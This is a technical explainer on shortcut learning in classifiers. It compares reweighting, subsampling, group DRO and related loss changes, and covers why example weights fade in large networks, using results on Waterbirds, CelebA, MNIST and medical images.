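The rule that looks only at the background is right 95% of the time without weights, 50% with equal-group weights, and 63% with independence weights. The background no longer helps with independence weights, because landbirds remain 77% of the weighted set and no rule based on the background can beat the 77% accuracy of always answering "landbird".

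Subsampling discards pictures until the groups are equal. The smallest group has 56, so the developers keep 56 from each group, or 224 in all, and lose 95.3% of the training set. Making the background independent of the kind of bird, without equalising the groups, would require discarding far fewer. Keeping every landbird, all 56 waterbirds on land and three waterbirds on water would leave 3,741 pictures, with about 5% of each kind of bird on water. But a network would have only 59 waterbirds to learn from, and could be right 98% of the time by calling every bird a landbird. Reweighting keeps all 4,795 pictures but gives 56 of them a quarter of the total weight. Only experiments can show whether subsampling or reweighting works better.

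Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues point out in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) that balancing only the labels or only the shortcut values is not enough. If developers weight Waterbirds so that landbirds and waterbirds count equally, 95% of each kind still appears on the matching background, so predicting the bird type from the background is still right 95% of the time. If they balance only the land and water backgrounds, the same prediction is right 92% of the time.

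### Why the background stops helping

Weights change how much each group counts, but not what the pictures inside a group look like. Suppose a picture consists of a bird, $x_b$, and a background, $x_s$. Suppose also that the bird's appearance depends only on its label, and the background's only on whether it is land or water. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given the whole picture is

$$p(y \mid x_b, x_s) \;\propto\; p(x_b \mid y)\,\sum_a p(y,a)\,p(x_s \mid a)$$

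where $\propto$ means equal up to a factor that is the same for every label. The label and the background meet in $p(y,a)$, and that is how the background influences the best prediction. After weighting, $q(y)\,q(a)$ takes the place of $p(y,a)$, and the formula comes apart:

$$q(y \mid x_b, x_s) \;\propto\; q(y)\,p(x_b \mid y)\,\times\,\sum_a q(a)\,p(x_s \mid a)$$

The sum no longer contains $y$, so it is the same for landbirds and waterbirds and cancels. The background therefore has no effect on the best prediction.

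Weighting changes the best prediction most for a bird so blurred that its shape fits both labels equally well. On the original data, the best prediction gives this bird an 85% chance of being a waterbird if the background is water and 1.6% if it is land. With independence weights the chance is 23% on either background, and with equal-group weights it is 50%. For a bird whose shape is unmistakable, the best prediction is the same with or without weights.

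This argument applies to the best possible predictor on the weighted data, and training may find a different one. After weighting, the shortcut no longer predicts the label, but it is still as available to the network because the water covers as many pixels as before. In the experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues where 50% of backgrounds matched, the network's accuracy on its worst group was still about three points lower with backgrounds than without them.

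Idrissi and colleagues give a small example where balancing overcame a large difference in availability. They trained a linear classifier on a primary feature, a shortcut feature scaled to be four times as large, and 1,200 columns of noise. The primary feature always matched the label, and the shortcut had a correlation of 0.8 with the label. With ordinary training, the classifier relied on the shortcut and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. After subsampling, it relied on the primary feature. Reweighting also worked, but only when the researchers stopped training at the right moment.

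In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared nineteen training methods, including ordinary training, on text where the relationship between source and label changed between training and testing. They conclude that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline against newer methods.

### When balanced data still contain a shortcut

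The cancellation above rests on assumptions about the pictures, and Schrouff and colleagues turn such assumptions into a theorem. They divide the picture into a part connected with the label but not with the shortcut, such as the bird, and everything else. The best predictor on data with independence weights remains the best under any other link between shortcut and label if two conditions hold:

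- among pictures with the same label, the primary part does not vary with the shortcut;
- in the weighted data, nothing else in the picture helps to predict the label once the primary part is known.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may also work when they are not met. To study such cases, the researchers used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network classified digits as below 5 or above 5, and red or blue noise at the top of each image served as the shortcut feature. They tested every network on images in which the added noise was unrelated to the label.

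| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise colour strongly linked to the label | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Balanced for the noise colour | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Balanced for one factor, with a second shortcut present | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Balanced for one factor, with a colour that also depends on the label | 67.2% | 0.0% |

The second shortcut was a green cross at the top left or top right of the image. The researchers balanced the label against the noise colour but not against the cross, so the position of the cross still predicted the label. Balancing acts only on features that the developers labelled, so a network can switch to another shortcut that remains in the data.

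The zero in the last row has a different cause. The researchers balanced the label against a hidden factor that was 0 or 1, and coloured the noise blue if either the factor or the label was 1. Red noise then appears only when both are 0, so every red training image has label 0. If the four combinations are equally common, predicting the label from colour alone is right 75% of the time, even though the hidden factor is independent of the label. A network that learns "red means 0" gets every red image with label 1 wrong once the colours no longer follow the label, which fits the score of 0%. The fur colour of bears is a more natural example, since it depends on both the animal and its surroundings. For the digits, a training penalty that made predictions independent of the hidden factor within each label raised worst-group accuracy markedly. The same penalty reduced it to chance when the problem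 was the green cross, so developers need to know which of the two problems they have.

Differences in labelling can also violate the first condition. In the pneumonia study, labelling was looser at Mount Sinai, so scans with faint signs are probably more common among its positives than elsewhere. Even if the hospitals' disease rates were equalised, a faint shadow would still be more likely to be labelled positive at Mount Sinai, and a network could still lower its loss by recognising the hospital.

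Nobody can list everything that varies in photographs, so it is hard to know whether the conditions hold. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to detect blond hair on a balanced set of 4,096 CelebA pictures. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 31.4% for a network trained on the unbalanced data, but this was still far below its average accuracy of 83.9%. Pretraining on ImageNet narrowed the gap only slightly. The researchers suspect that other attributes linked to hair colour are responsible, because the independence penalty again led to poor worst-group accuracy. This evidence is indirect, and they found no strong correlation between hair colour and any single attribute in the balanced data.

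### Several shortcuts and empty groups

If developers know of several shortcuts, they can treat each combination of values as one value of $a$ and use the same formulas. The number of groups is the number of labels times the number of combinations. With two labels and $k$ shortcuts that each take two values, this comes to

$$2 \times 2^k = 2^{k+1}$$

One shortcut gives four groups, two give eight and five give 64, but the number of pictures stays the same. Suppose the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land were taken with two types of camera, 95% of them with the same type. The rarer type then has three pictures, so subsampling to eight equal groups leaves 24 pictures in the training set. Even if every new shortcut split the 56 pictures evenly, the sixth new one would leave an average of less than one picture per group.

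Balancing each shortcut separately avoids this growth but can miss a combination of shortcuts. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of waterbirds on land in phone pictures, waterbirds on water in pictures from other cameras, landbirds on water in phone pictures, and landbirds on land in pictures from other cameras. Background or camera type alone predicts the label half the time, which is no better than chance. Together they predict it perfectly, and a network with nonlinear units can learn the combination.

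Sagawa and colleagues split CelebA into 64 groups, replacing gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and adding glasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. They trained with group DRO, which shifts weight towards whichever group has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when gender was the only attribute and 37.8% with ordinary training. Using lipstick and four irrelevant attributes instead of gender therefore lowered this accuracy by about eight points. Subsampling may reduce accuracy more, because it cuts every group down to the size of the smallest.

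If a group is empty, $p(y,a)$ is zero and its weight is undefined. Resampling cannot add waterbirds on land to a dataset that has none, so the developers must photograph some or make them. Kirichenko and colleagues made their version of Waterbirds with 50% matching backgrounds by replacing the backgrounds of as few birds as possible, which works out at about 2,160 of the 4,795 pictures. This keeps every bird in the training set, but it was possible only because Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds placed on backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues note that more examples of CelebA's rare groups cannot be generated this way.

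### Learning the weights from a representation

Group weights need a shortcut that takes a few separate values and a label for it on each picture. Some shortcuts, such as colour, vary continuously. Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, start instead from a representation $r(x)$, a list of numbers computed from the picture that captures the unwanted cue. They measure how strongly the dataset favours it by

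$$B = 1 - \frac{R}{H}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the labels, which is the average loss of a classifier that ignores the picture and assigns each label a probability equal to its overall frequency. $R$ is the lowest average loss that a linear classifier can reach from $r(x)$. The bias $B$ is 0 if the representation doesn't help the classifier, since $R$ then equals $H$, and 1 if it lets the classifier predict the label perfectly. For Waterbirds, with $r(x)$ recording only land or water, $H$ is 0.54, $R$ is 0.17 and the bias is 0.69. Independence weights and equal-group weights both reduce the bias to 0.

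REPAIR gives each picture its own weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and looks for the weights that make the bias as small as possible:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\theta}\;\; 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i \log P(y_i \mid r(x_i);\theta)}{\sum_i w_i \log p_w(y_i)}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the linear classifier's own settings and $p_w(y)$ for the weighted frequency of label $y$. The procedure alternates between two steps. It improves the classifier on the weighted pictures, which gives a better estimate of the bias, and then adjusts the weights to lower that estimate, mainly by raising them for pictures the classifier gets wrong. At the end, the developers can keep every picture with a weight of at least 0.5, keep the half with the highest weights, overall or within each class, or keep each picture with probability $w_i$.

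Li and Vasconcelos first tried this on MNIST digits, giving each digit a different typical colour. When the colours hardly overlapped, a network trained on the coloured digits did little better than chance on the original grey ones. Every method of using the weights reduced the bias towards colour and improved accuracy on the grey digits. Keeping a random half of the pictures did not reduce the bias in the same way, so the gain came from which pictures remained.

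They then applied the method to videos of human actions, with features from single frames as the unwanted representation. Nobody had set this shortcut by hand, which makes the test relevant to still images too. They trained a video network on Kinetics, a collection of online clips, and tested it on twelve actions from HMDB51, whose clips come from films and other sources. Mean average precision, a score that runs from 0 to 100%, was 61.5% when they used all the training clips. It rose slightly, to between 63.1% and 63.5%, when they used only the 75%, 50% or 25% of clips with the highest weights. In seven of the twelve classes, less bias was associated with a better score.

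The method removes whatever a linear classifier can extract from $r(x)$, even if the developers want to keep it. Colour was a safe choice for the digits because a digit's colour does not encode its shape. The internal features of an ImageNet network would be a poor choice for Waterbirds because they encode the bird as well as the background. REPAIR would then give high weights to birds that those features do not identify well, which would weaken the primary feature along with the shortcut. Developers do not need a shortcut label on every picture, but they still need a representation that contains the shortcut and leaves out the primary feature.

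### Can any feature be made primary?

So far, the weights have favoured the feature that defines the label, and they can't make any other feature more predictive than that one. A weight changes how much a picture counts but not its label, so in Waterbirds a rule that recognises the bird correctly stays right under every weighting. The background can at best become equally predictive, if the developers remove all 240 pictures where it doesn't match the bird, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for their version with 100% matching.

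The network then relies on whichever of the two features is more available. The network trained on that version could recognise the birds, but it still followed the background in many of the pictures where the two disagreed. Developers who wanted a background classifier would have come closer to their aim, but only because the background happened to be the more available feature.

Relabelling the pictures by habitat reliably makes the background the primary feature. The sampling weights stay the same, because $p(y)\,p(a)/p(y,a)$ doesn't change when $y$ and $a$ are swapped. A network trained on the same 224 subsampled pictures can therefore learn to recognise birds or habitats, depending only on the labels. With habitat labels, the bird becomes the potential shortcut. In the reversed task that Kirichenko and colleagues ran, the networks did poorly when a bird from the other habitat stood in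 front of the background.

The limit is less strict when no feature matches the label perfectly. If a primary feature matches the label in 90% of pictures and a shortcut does in 85%, with independent errors, then only the primary feature matches in 13.5% of pictures and only the shortcut in 8.5%. If the developers double the weight of that 8.5%, the shortcut matches the label in 86% of the weighted data and the primary feature in 83%. If the primary feature errs only because some labels are wrong, the extra weight goes to mislabelled pictures and rewards the network for using the shortcut to predict wrong labels.

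When a label depends on both features, developers can choose which one is sufficient on its own by leaving out a group of training images. Suppose the label is "waterbird on water", so a picture must have both to count as positive. If they leave out all landbirds on water, the background alone predicts the remaining labels perfectly, while the bird alone fails on waterbirds on land. If they leave out waterbirds on land instead, the bird alone is sufficient and the background isn't. Either way, the network will probably misclassify the omitted group under the original definition of the label.

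In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher studied images with a separate label for each feature. They generated sets of 10,000 images, each showing two to four solid shapes, and trained networks to report which of six shapes were present. In some sets, two of the shapes always appeared together or not at all, so each shape predicted the other's label as well as it predicted its own. In seven of the fifteen possible pairs, the network recognised one shape with more than 90% accuracy on uncorrelated test images and the other with 52% or less. The better-recognised shape in all seven was a cone or a torus (a ring), which the researchers think have more distinctive features. In the other eight pairs, neither shape reached 90%. When two features predict a label equally well, a network can therefore learn just one of them or learn both poorly.

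When the correlation was high but not perfect, some images showed only one of the two shapes. Heidemann and colleagues multiplied the loss on those images by a weight and trained a separate network for each shape. The table gives accuracy on uncorrelated test images and the weight that produced each result. An icosphere is a ball made of flat triangles.

| Shape to recognise | Correlated with | Correlation | Before weighting | After weighting | Weight |
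|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% | 12 |
| Cube | Cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 12 |
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% | 14 |
| Cube | Cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% | 18 |

None of these networks became as accurate as one trained without the correlation. At a correlation of 0.94, one possible reason is that the weights were too small to balance the groups. If each shape appears in half the images, 3% of the images show only one shape of the pair at that correlation. These images need a weight of about 32 to count as much as the other 97%, but the researchers plotted weights only up to about 20. Another possible reason is that 3% of 10,000 images is only 300, and weighting adds no new examples of an icosphere without a torus. When the researchers reduced the training data, accuracy on the icosphere began to fall at lower correlations. They tested the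 weighting on artificial images with one correlated pair at a time, and real datasets usually contain several such pairs.

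## Is it better to reweight examples or to discard them?

Weighted training on all 4,795 Waterbirds images and ordinary training on a balanced 224 are both meant to make every group count equally, so that the background no longer predicts the bird. In large networks, the weighted version often does worse, even though it has far more birds to learn from. If training continues until the network fits every image, the weights lose most of their effect, but discarding images still works. If the developers stop training early or restrain the network in some other way, the two methods perform within about two points of each other on the standard image datasets.

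### Why the effect of weights fades

Weights placed on training examples can lose their effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used 5,000 images of each animal and multiplied the loss on one of the two by factors as small as 1/256. Early in training, these weights changed how often the network labelled images as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, the share of test images it labelled as dogs no longer had any clear relation to the weights.

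Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks with the same weighting but different random starting points. The 82% is somewhat inflated because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine networks for each weighting, which averages out some of the random variation. Discarding images of one animal did have a lasting effect, as the network then gave the other label more often, even when the loss was weighted to compensate. The experiment included no shortcut, so it shows how the weights affect a network's predictions but not whether weighting or discarding changes which feature the network relies on.

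The form of the standard loss explains the fading. Let $m$ be the score in favour of an image's correct label, so that $m$ is positive when the network is right. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ once $m$ is well above zero. With an example weight $W$ it becomes

$$W e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln W)}$$

so the weight acts like a fixed deduction of $\ln W$ from the score. Equal-group weights in Waterbirds make a waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land, and $\ln 62$ is 4.1. The two images therefore have the same loss when the waterbird's score is 4.1 higher. When a typical score is 2, that means 6.1 against 2. But once every training image is on the right side of the boundary, the network can lower its loss further by scaling up all its scores. At scores around 100, the same weights call for 104.1 against 100. Scaling all scores together doesn't move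 the boundary between the labels, so only their proportions matter, and these are now nearly equal.

Soudry and colleagues proved that when a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly, training moves it toward the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training points. That boundary depends on where the points lie, so discarding examples can move it, but reweighting them does not as long as every weight stays positive.

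The effect of the weights fades slowly, however. Byrd and Lipton found that the fading began long after the network had reached perfect accuracy on the training set. BERT, a text network that developers typically fine-tune for three or four epochs, took more than 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights. Many developers will therefore stop training while their weights still have some effect, without knowing how much.

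### Which examples does a network memorise?

The fading influence of the example weights explains why a reweighted network ends up like an ordinarily trained one, but not why both rely on the shortcut. A large network could also fit every training image by using the primary feature and memorising the few exceptions. In their 2020 study of network size, Sagawa and colleagues proposed that training favours the solution that requires less memorising.

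They tested this on artificial data with 3,000 points, 90% of which had a shortcut feature that matched the label. Each feature consisted of 100 numbers centred at +1 or −1, with a noise variance of 100 for the primary feature and 1 for the shortcut. Averaging 100 numbers divides the variance by 100, so the primary feature's average has a variance of 1 and the wrong sign for 15.9% of points. The shortcut's average almost never has the wrong sign, so a rule based on it fails only on the 300 points where the shortcut and label disagree.

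Suppose the network has to memorise exactly the points that its rule gets wrong. Subsampling to four groups of 150 changes the counts as follows.

| Training set | To memorise with the shortcut | To memorise with the primary feature |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 points | 300 | about 476 |
| 600 points, groups equal | 300 | about 95 |

Relying on the shortcut requires less memorising on the full data, but after subsampling, relying on the primary feature requires less. Reweighting doesn't change the number of points to memorise, because a point with a weight of nine is still one point. Subsampling keeps 600 of the 3,000 points, which is 20%, although the paper gives 10%. The shortcut and the primary feature would require equal memorising at about 1,890 points. By this count, discarding around 1,110 of the 2,700 majority points would be enough, so full balance may discard more than necessary.

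Sagawa and colleagues make the idea of memorising precise with a linear classifier that has one column for the primary feature, one for the shortcut and a very large number of columns of pure noise. Each training point has its own noise pattern, and with enough columns these patterns are almost at right angles to each other. The classifier can then change its score for one point by adding a multiple of that point's noise pattern to its weights, with almost no effect on any other point. If the squared length of a pattern is $\sigma^2$, raising one score by $m$ requires a multiple of $m/\sigma^2$ and adds

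$$\left(\frac{m}{\sigma^2}\right)^2 \sigma^2 = \frac{m^2}{\sigma^2}$$

to the squared length of the classifier's weights. The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the shortest weights that still gives every training point a score of at least 1 for its correct label. Every memorised point makes the weights longer. With the shortcut, the total cost grows with the number of minority points, and with a noisy primary feature it grows with the size of the whole training set.

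From this they prove that a sufficiently large model will be wrong on at least two thirds of the worst group, while a model trained with weights but without noise columns will be wrong on less than a quarter. The proof requires that at most one point in 2,001 goes against the shortcut, a far more extreme imbalance than the one in 20 in Waterbirds. In simulations with a milder imbalance of 10% minority points, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the error of very large ones levelled off at about 55%. Larger models were no longer worse when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise centred at zero, or when the groups were equal in size.

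They found the same pattern in images. On CelebA, they trained a ten-layer network with equal-group weights and varied its width (the number of features in each layer). The smallest network could not fit all the training images and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As the width increased, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose above 60%. With subsampling, which kept only 3.4% of the images, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted network's average of 11.3%. On Waterbirds, reweighted models that fitted all the training data had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, close to the 44% of ordinary training, while the best small model reached 26.6%.

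The memorisation account fits these results, but its central assumption is that the shortcut is less noisy than the primary feature. That is true of the artificial data but not obviously of Waterbirds, where the bird defines the label, so a network that could recognise every bird would have nothing to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a network might instead avoid an accurate primary feature because using it requires a more complex rule. That would make availability the cause, as in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues.

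### How a smaller dataset can give a better boundary

Discarding data can also help for a geometric reason, even when the primary feature isn't noisy. A maximum-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples of each group, and larger groups tend to have more extreme ones.

Suppose a single number measures how much a bird looks like a waterbird, and for each type of bird it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −3.5 for landbirds and 3.5 for waterbirds. The Waterbirds dataset has 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds against land backgrounds. On average, the most waterbird-like of these landbirds lies about 3.6 above the landbird centre, and the most landbird-like of these waterbirds lies about 2.3 below the waterbird centre. The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between these two birds, at about 0.64. Against water backgrounds, there are 1,057 waterbirds and 184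 landbirds, and the boundary is at about −0.27.

If the network can learn a separate boundary for each background, it will classify an ambiguous bird at 0 as a landbird on land and as a waterbird on water. It relies on the background even though the bird alone was enough to fit the training set. With the land boundary at 0.64, it misclassifies about nine times as many waterbirds on land as it would with the boundary at 0. Reweighting can't correct this, because it doesn't move the extreme examples. Subsampling to 56 birds per group puts both boundaries at 0 on average, though with so few birds their positions vary more from one sample to the next.

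The shift is larger when extreme examples are more common than in a bell curve. *Why does throwing away data improve worst-group error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) uses this behaviour of extremes to build a theory of discarding data.

### How early stopping and regularisation rescue reweighting

If the effect of example weights fades because the network's scores grow, anything that keeps the scores small should preserve it. Stopping training early does this directly. L2 regularisation, or weight decay, penalises large values of the network's own weights, and in Byrd and Lipton's experiments it preserved part of the effect of the example weights. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Developers often use it for the same purpose as L2 regularisation, but it doesn't limit the size of the network's weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales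 the values passing between layers, preserved some of the effect in a residual network, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

Sagawa and colleagues obtained similar results when they strengthened the penalty. Large reweighted networks stopped fitting every training image and did better on the worst group, though their average accuracy fell somewhat. On CelebA, a small network still did best. The penalty had relatively little effect on subsampled models. A developer who reweights must therefore tune the weight and the penalty together, because the effect of a weight of 21 depends on the penalty.

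Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods after careful tuning. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that started from ImageNet weights. For each method they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and kept the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The comparison also included group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the network whose worst group has the lowest loss:

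$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(x_i, y_i;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's own weights and $n_g$ for the number of images in group $g$. In practice, it gives each group a weight and updates it at every step, multiplying it by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss, and then rescaling so that the weights add up to 1. Idrissi and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.1. If one group's loss stays at 2.3 and another's at 0.11, the first group's weight grows about ninefold relative to the second's in ten steps. Group weights from a formula depend only on the counts, whereas these respond to how hard each group is to learn.

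The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% ± 3.7 | 85.5% ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3% ± 1.8 | 87.6% ± 1.6 |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6% ± 2.3 | 89.1% ± 1.1 |
| Group DRO | 86.9% ± 1.1 | 87.1% ± 3.4 |

Subsampling beats reweighting by 1.3 points on CelebA and 1.5 points on Waterbirds. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the three group methods on either dataset. After this much tuning, there is little reason to prefer any one of them for its accuracy.

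The methods differ more in how much they depend on tuning. On Waterbirds, the best reweighted network trained for only 3 of a possible 360 epochs, with a weight decay of 1. The best subsampled network trained for about 175 epochs, with a weight decay of 0.01. When the researchers allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, reweighting lost 12 points, group DRO lost 10.3 and subsampling lost 1.5, averaged over two image datasets and two text datasets. Group DRO is vulnerable for much the same reason as reweighting. When a network fits every training image, the loss for every group is close to zero, so the updates have almost no effect. Subsampling was also the fastest, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 33 for reweighting and 39 for group DRO.

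Idrissi and colleagues suggest that early-stopped reweighting works partly because it resembles subsampling, since by the time training stops the network has seen every rare image many times but only some of the common ones. They say it has seen 44% of CelebA's majority examples after three epochs, which seems too low. If an epoch consists of as many draws as there are training images, and each of the four groups receives a quarter of them, the network has seen about 82% of the largest group by then. Their table of best settings gives 6.2 epochs, by which time the share is about 97%. On CelebA, at least, small scores explain the method's success better than unseen images do.

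How the researchers selected models mattered more than which training method they used. When they selected settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell by 10.4 points for subsampling, 17.2 for reweighting and 15.6 for ordinary training. Using group labels in training raised it by 5.3 points, from 73.5% for ordinary training to 78.8% for subsampling. If developers can label the shortcut feature on only some of their images, it is therefore better to label the validation set first.

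Fully balancing the groups can be excessive, as it is for MultiNLI, one of the text datasets. A network trained on MultiNLI decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is the presence of negation words such as "never". Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain one, so the network has to learn other features anyway. Equalising the six groups by subsampling discards about 96% of the data to remove a shortcut that affects a small part of it. Group DRO reached 78.0% accuracy on the worst group, against 69.6% for reweighting and 68.9% for subsampling.

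### When discarding removes the wrong images

Developers without group labels sometimes balance only the labels. The shortcut still predicts the label, but balancing can raise or lower worst-group accuracy. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues studied label balancing in ConvNeXt-V2, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, which they fine-tuned without early stopping. They balanced the labels by discarding images of the more common label, drawing images of the rarer label more often, or increasing the loss on them.

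On CelebA, the two weighting methods collapsed during training and ended up no better on the worst group than training without any balancing. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on blond men, whose images the network saw far more often or weighted far more heavily than others. Discarding worked better, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. The group counts suggest that this is because balancing the labels discards only images of people who aren't blond, which show similar numbers of women and men. All 1,387 blond men remain, and their share of the training set rises from 0.9% to 2.9%.

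On Waterbirds, discarding images lowered accuracy on the worst group. The more common label, "landbird", includes a rare group, the 184 images of landbirds on water. Cutting the landbirds to 1,113 leaves about 56 of these and reduces their share of the training set from 3.8% to 2.5%. Idrissi and colleagues also found that subsampling by label gave lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than ordinary training, 82.4% against 85.5%. Before discarding images by label alone, developers should check whether the larger class contains a group that is already too small to lose examples.

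LaBonte and colleagues propose a mixture of the two methods, discarding some of the common images and then drawing the rare ones more often to correct the remaining imbalance. On Waterbirds, reducing the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds from 3.3:1 to 2:1 and then sampling the labels equally gave 81.1% accuracy on the worst group, against 79.9% for sampling alone. This 1.2-point gap is weak evidence for the mixture because each method was run only three times. On CelebA, the mixture reduced the collapse but did not beat discarding.

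They also revisited the effect of network size, using models with 3.4 to 101 million parameters. With a suitable form of label balancing, larger pretrained networks generally did better on the worst group. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they continued to improve well past the size at which they fitted the whole training set. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form of it, larger networks did no better or did worse. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier found that larger reweighted networks did worse, but they had trained either small networks from scratch or linear models on fixed features, so their conclusion is limited to those conditions. The trend also depends on the type of network. When LaBonte and colleagues trained ResNets of different sizes on CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but did not make larger networks do relatively better.

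Equal numbers of examples do not make the groups equally easy to classify. In the networks with the best label balancing, internal features varied more within the rare group of each label than within the common one. The measure was the largest eigenvalue of each group's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which its features spread most. It was at least as large for the rare group in every case except one run on CelebA. A more spread-out group has more examples near or across the decision boundary, which could explain part of the remaining accuracy gap, though the study shows only that greater spread and the accuracy gap tend to occur together.

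The image results so far come from convolutional networks, which build their features by passing small filters over the picture. Vision transformers, which relate all parts of a picture to one another, may respond differently. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting also fades in BERT, a transformer for text, so the fading, at least, isn't specific to convolutional networks.

### Losses that do not fade, and weights beyond balance

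Discarding data is a crude way to obtain a lasting effect, and some researchers have changed the loss instead. Kini and colleagues proposed one with three settings for each group $g$:

$$\omega_g \ln\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_g m + \iota_g}\right)$$

The factor $\omega_g$ is an ordinary example weight, and $\iota_g$ is a constant subtracted from the scaled score. For large scores the loss is close to $\omega_g e^{\iota_g} e^{-\Delta_g m}$, so both settings simply multiply the loss by a constant, and their effect fades as the scores grow. The factor $\Delta_g$ multiplies the score itself, so its effect persists however large the scores become. A group with half the $\Delta$ of another needs twice the score to reach the same exponent, whether the scores are around 2 or around 100.

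*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022) analysed this loss for linear classifiers with far more dimensions than training points. Setting $\Delta_g$ roughly equal to the group's share of the data keeps the worst-group error small even under extreme imbalance, if the primary feature's signal is at least as strong as the shortcut's. The trained classifier gives each group scores proportional to $1/\Delta_g$. In Waterbirds, the birds on the wrong background would get scores about 19 times as high as the others. Adjusting the loss only by a fixed amount leaves an error that does not vanish when the imbalance and the shortcut are both strong.

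The proof needs more dimensions than the square of the number of training points, which for Waterbirds means more than 23 million. Behnia and colleagues believe they could relax this condition. Their result shows that weights don't have to fail when a large model is trained on all the data, but a proof for linear models can't establish that the loss works as well in a deep image network.

Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, question whether equal groups are the right target at all. At each training step, their method draws two batches of images with the labels equally common in both. In the first batch, the shortcut is as common within each label as in the original data. The second is closer to balance. The method compares the gradients of the two batches, which are the directions in which each would change the network's weights,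 and continues from the first through the second and beyond. If a share $\alpha$ of the images with some label has a given shortcut value, and the shortcut has $A$ possible values, the effect on average is to train on data in which the share is

$$\alpha + c(\beta + 1)\left(\frac{1}{A} - \alpha\right)$$

where $c$ sets how balanced the second batch is and $\beta$ how far to extrapolate. Among Waterbirds' waterbirds, 5% are on land. When $c(\beta+1)$ is 0 the share stays at 5%, and when it is 1 it becomes 50%, as in group balancing. At 1.2 it is 59%, so the rare group becomes the common one.

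Going past balance may help because the network has only 56 different waterbirds on land to learn from, so it tends to do worse on them even when the groups have equal weight. But going past balance also creates a correlation in the opposite direction. If 59% of waterbirds are on land and 59% of landbirds are on water, the rule "land means waterbird" is right 59% of the time, and with a larger $\beta$ the network could learn this reversed shortcut. Developers would therefore have to tune $\beta$ on a validation set with group labels. Asaad and colleagues report results that match and often exceed those of existing methods on five image datasets and one text dataset. But on average their method is still a form of weighting, so its effect should fade in a linear model trained to convergence, as with any other positive weights.

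### Oversampling in medical images

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* gives an idea of how well weighting works with the usual rule for when to stop training. Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks on three datasets in which the shortcut matched the label in 95% of images. In the first, the networks sorted handwritten digits into low and high, and the shortcut was stroke thickness. In the second, they detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In the third, they detected drusen, which are deposits under the retina, in eye scans, and the shortcut was an artificial filter applied to the scans.

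The researchers balanced the groups by oversampling, which repeats images from the rare groups. They also tried to separate the internal features for the diagnosis from those for the shortcut by penalizing the distance correlation between them, a measure of statistical dependence. The table gives the AUC on test images where the correlation between shortcut and diagnosis was reversed, so the shortcut pointed to the wrong label 95% of the time.

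| Training | Digits | Fluid around the lungs | Drusen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Oversampling | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Penalty | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Oversampling and penalty | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Oversampling alone removed most of the damage on the X-rays, where ordinary training had done slightly worse than chance. This doesn't contradict the evidence on fading, because Müller and Berens used weight decay and kept the network with the lowest validation loss. With oversampling, training on the X-rays converged after only two epochs. The benchmark did not include subsampling, so it doesn't show whether oversampling or subsampling is better for medical images. The penalty added a clear gain only on the eye scans.

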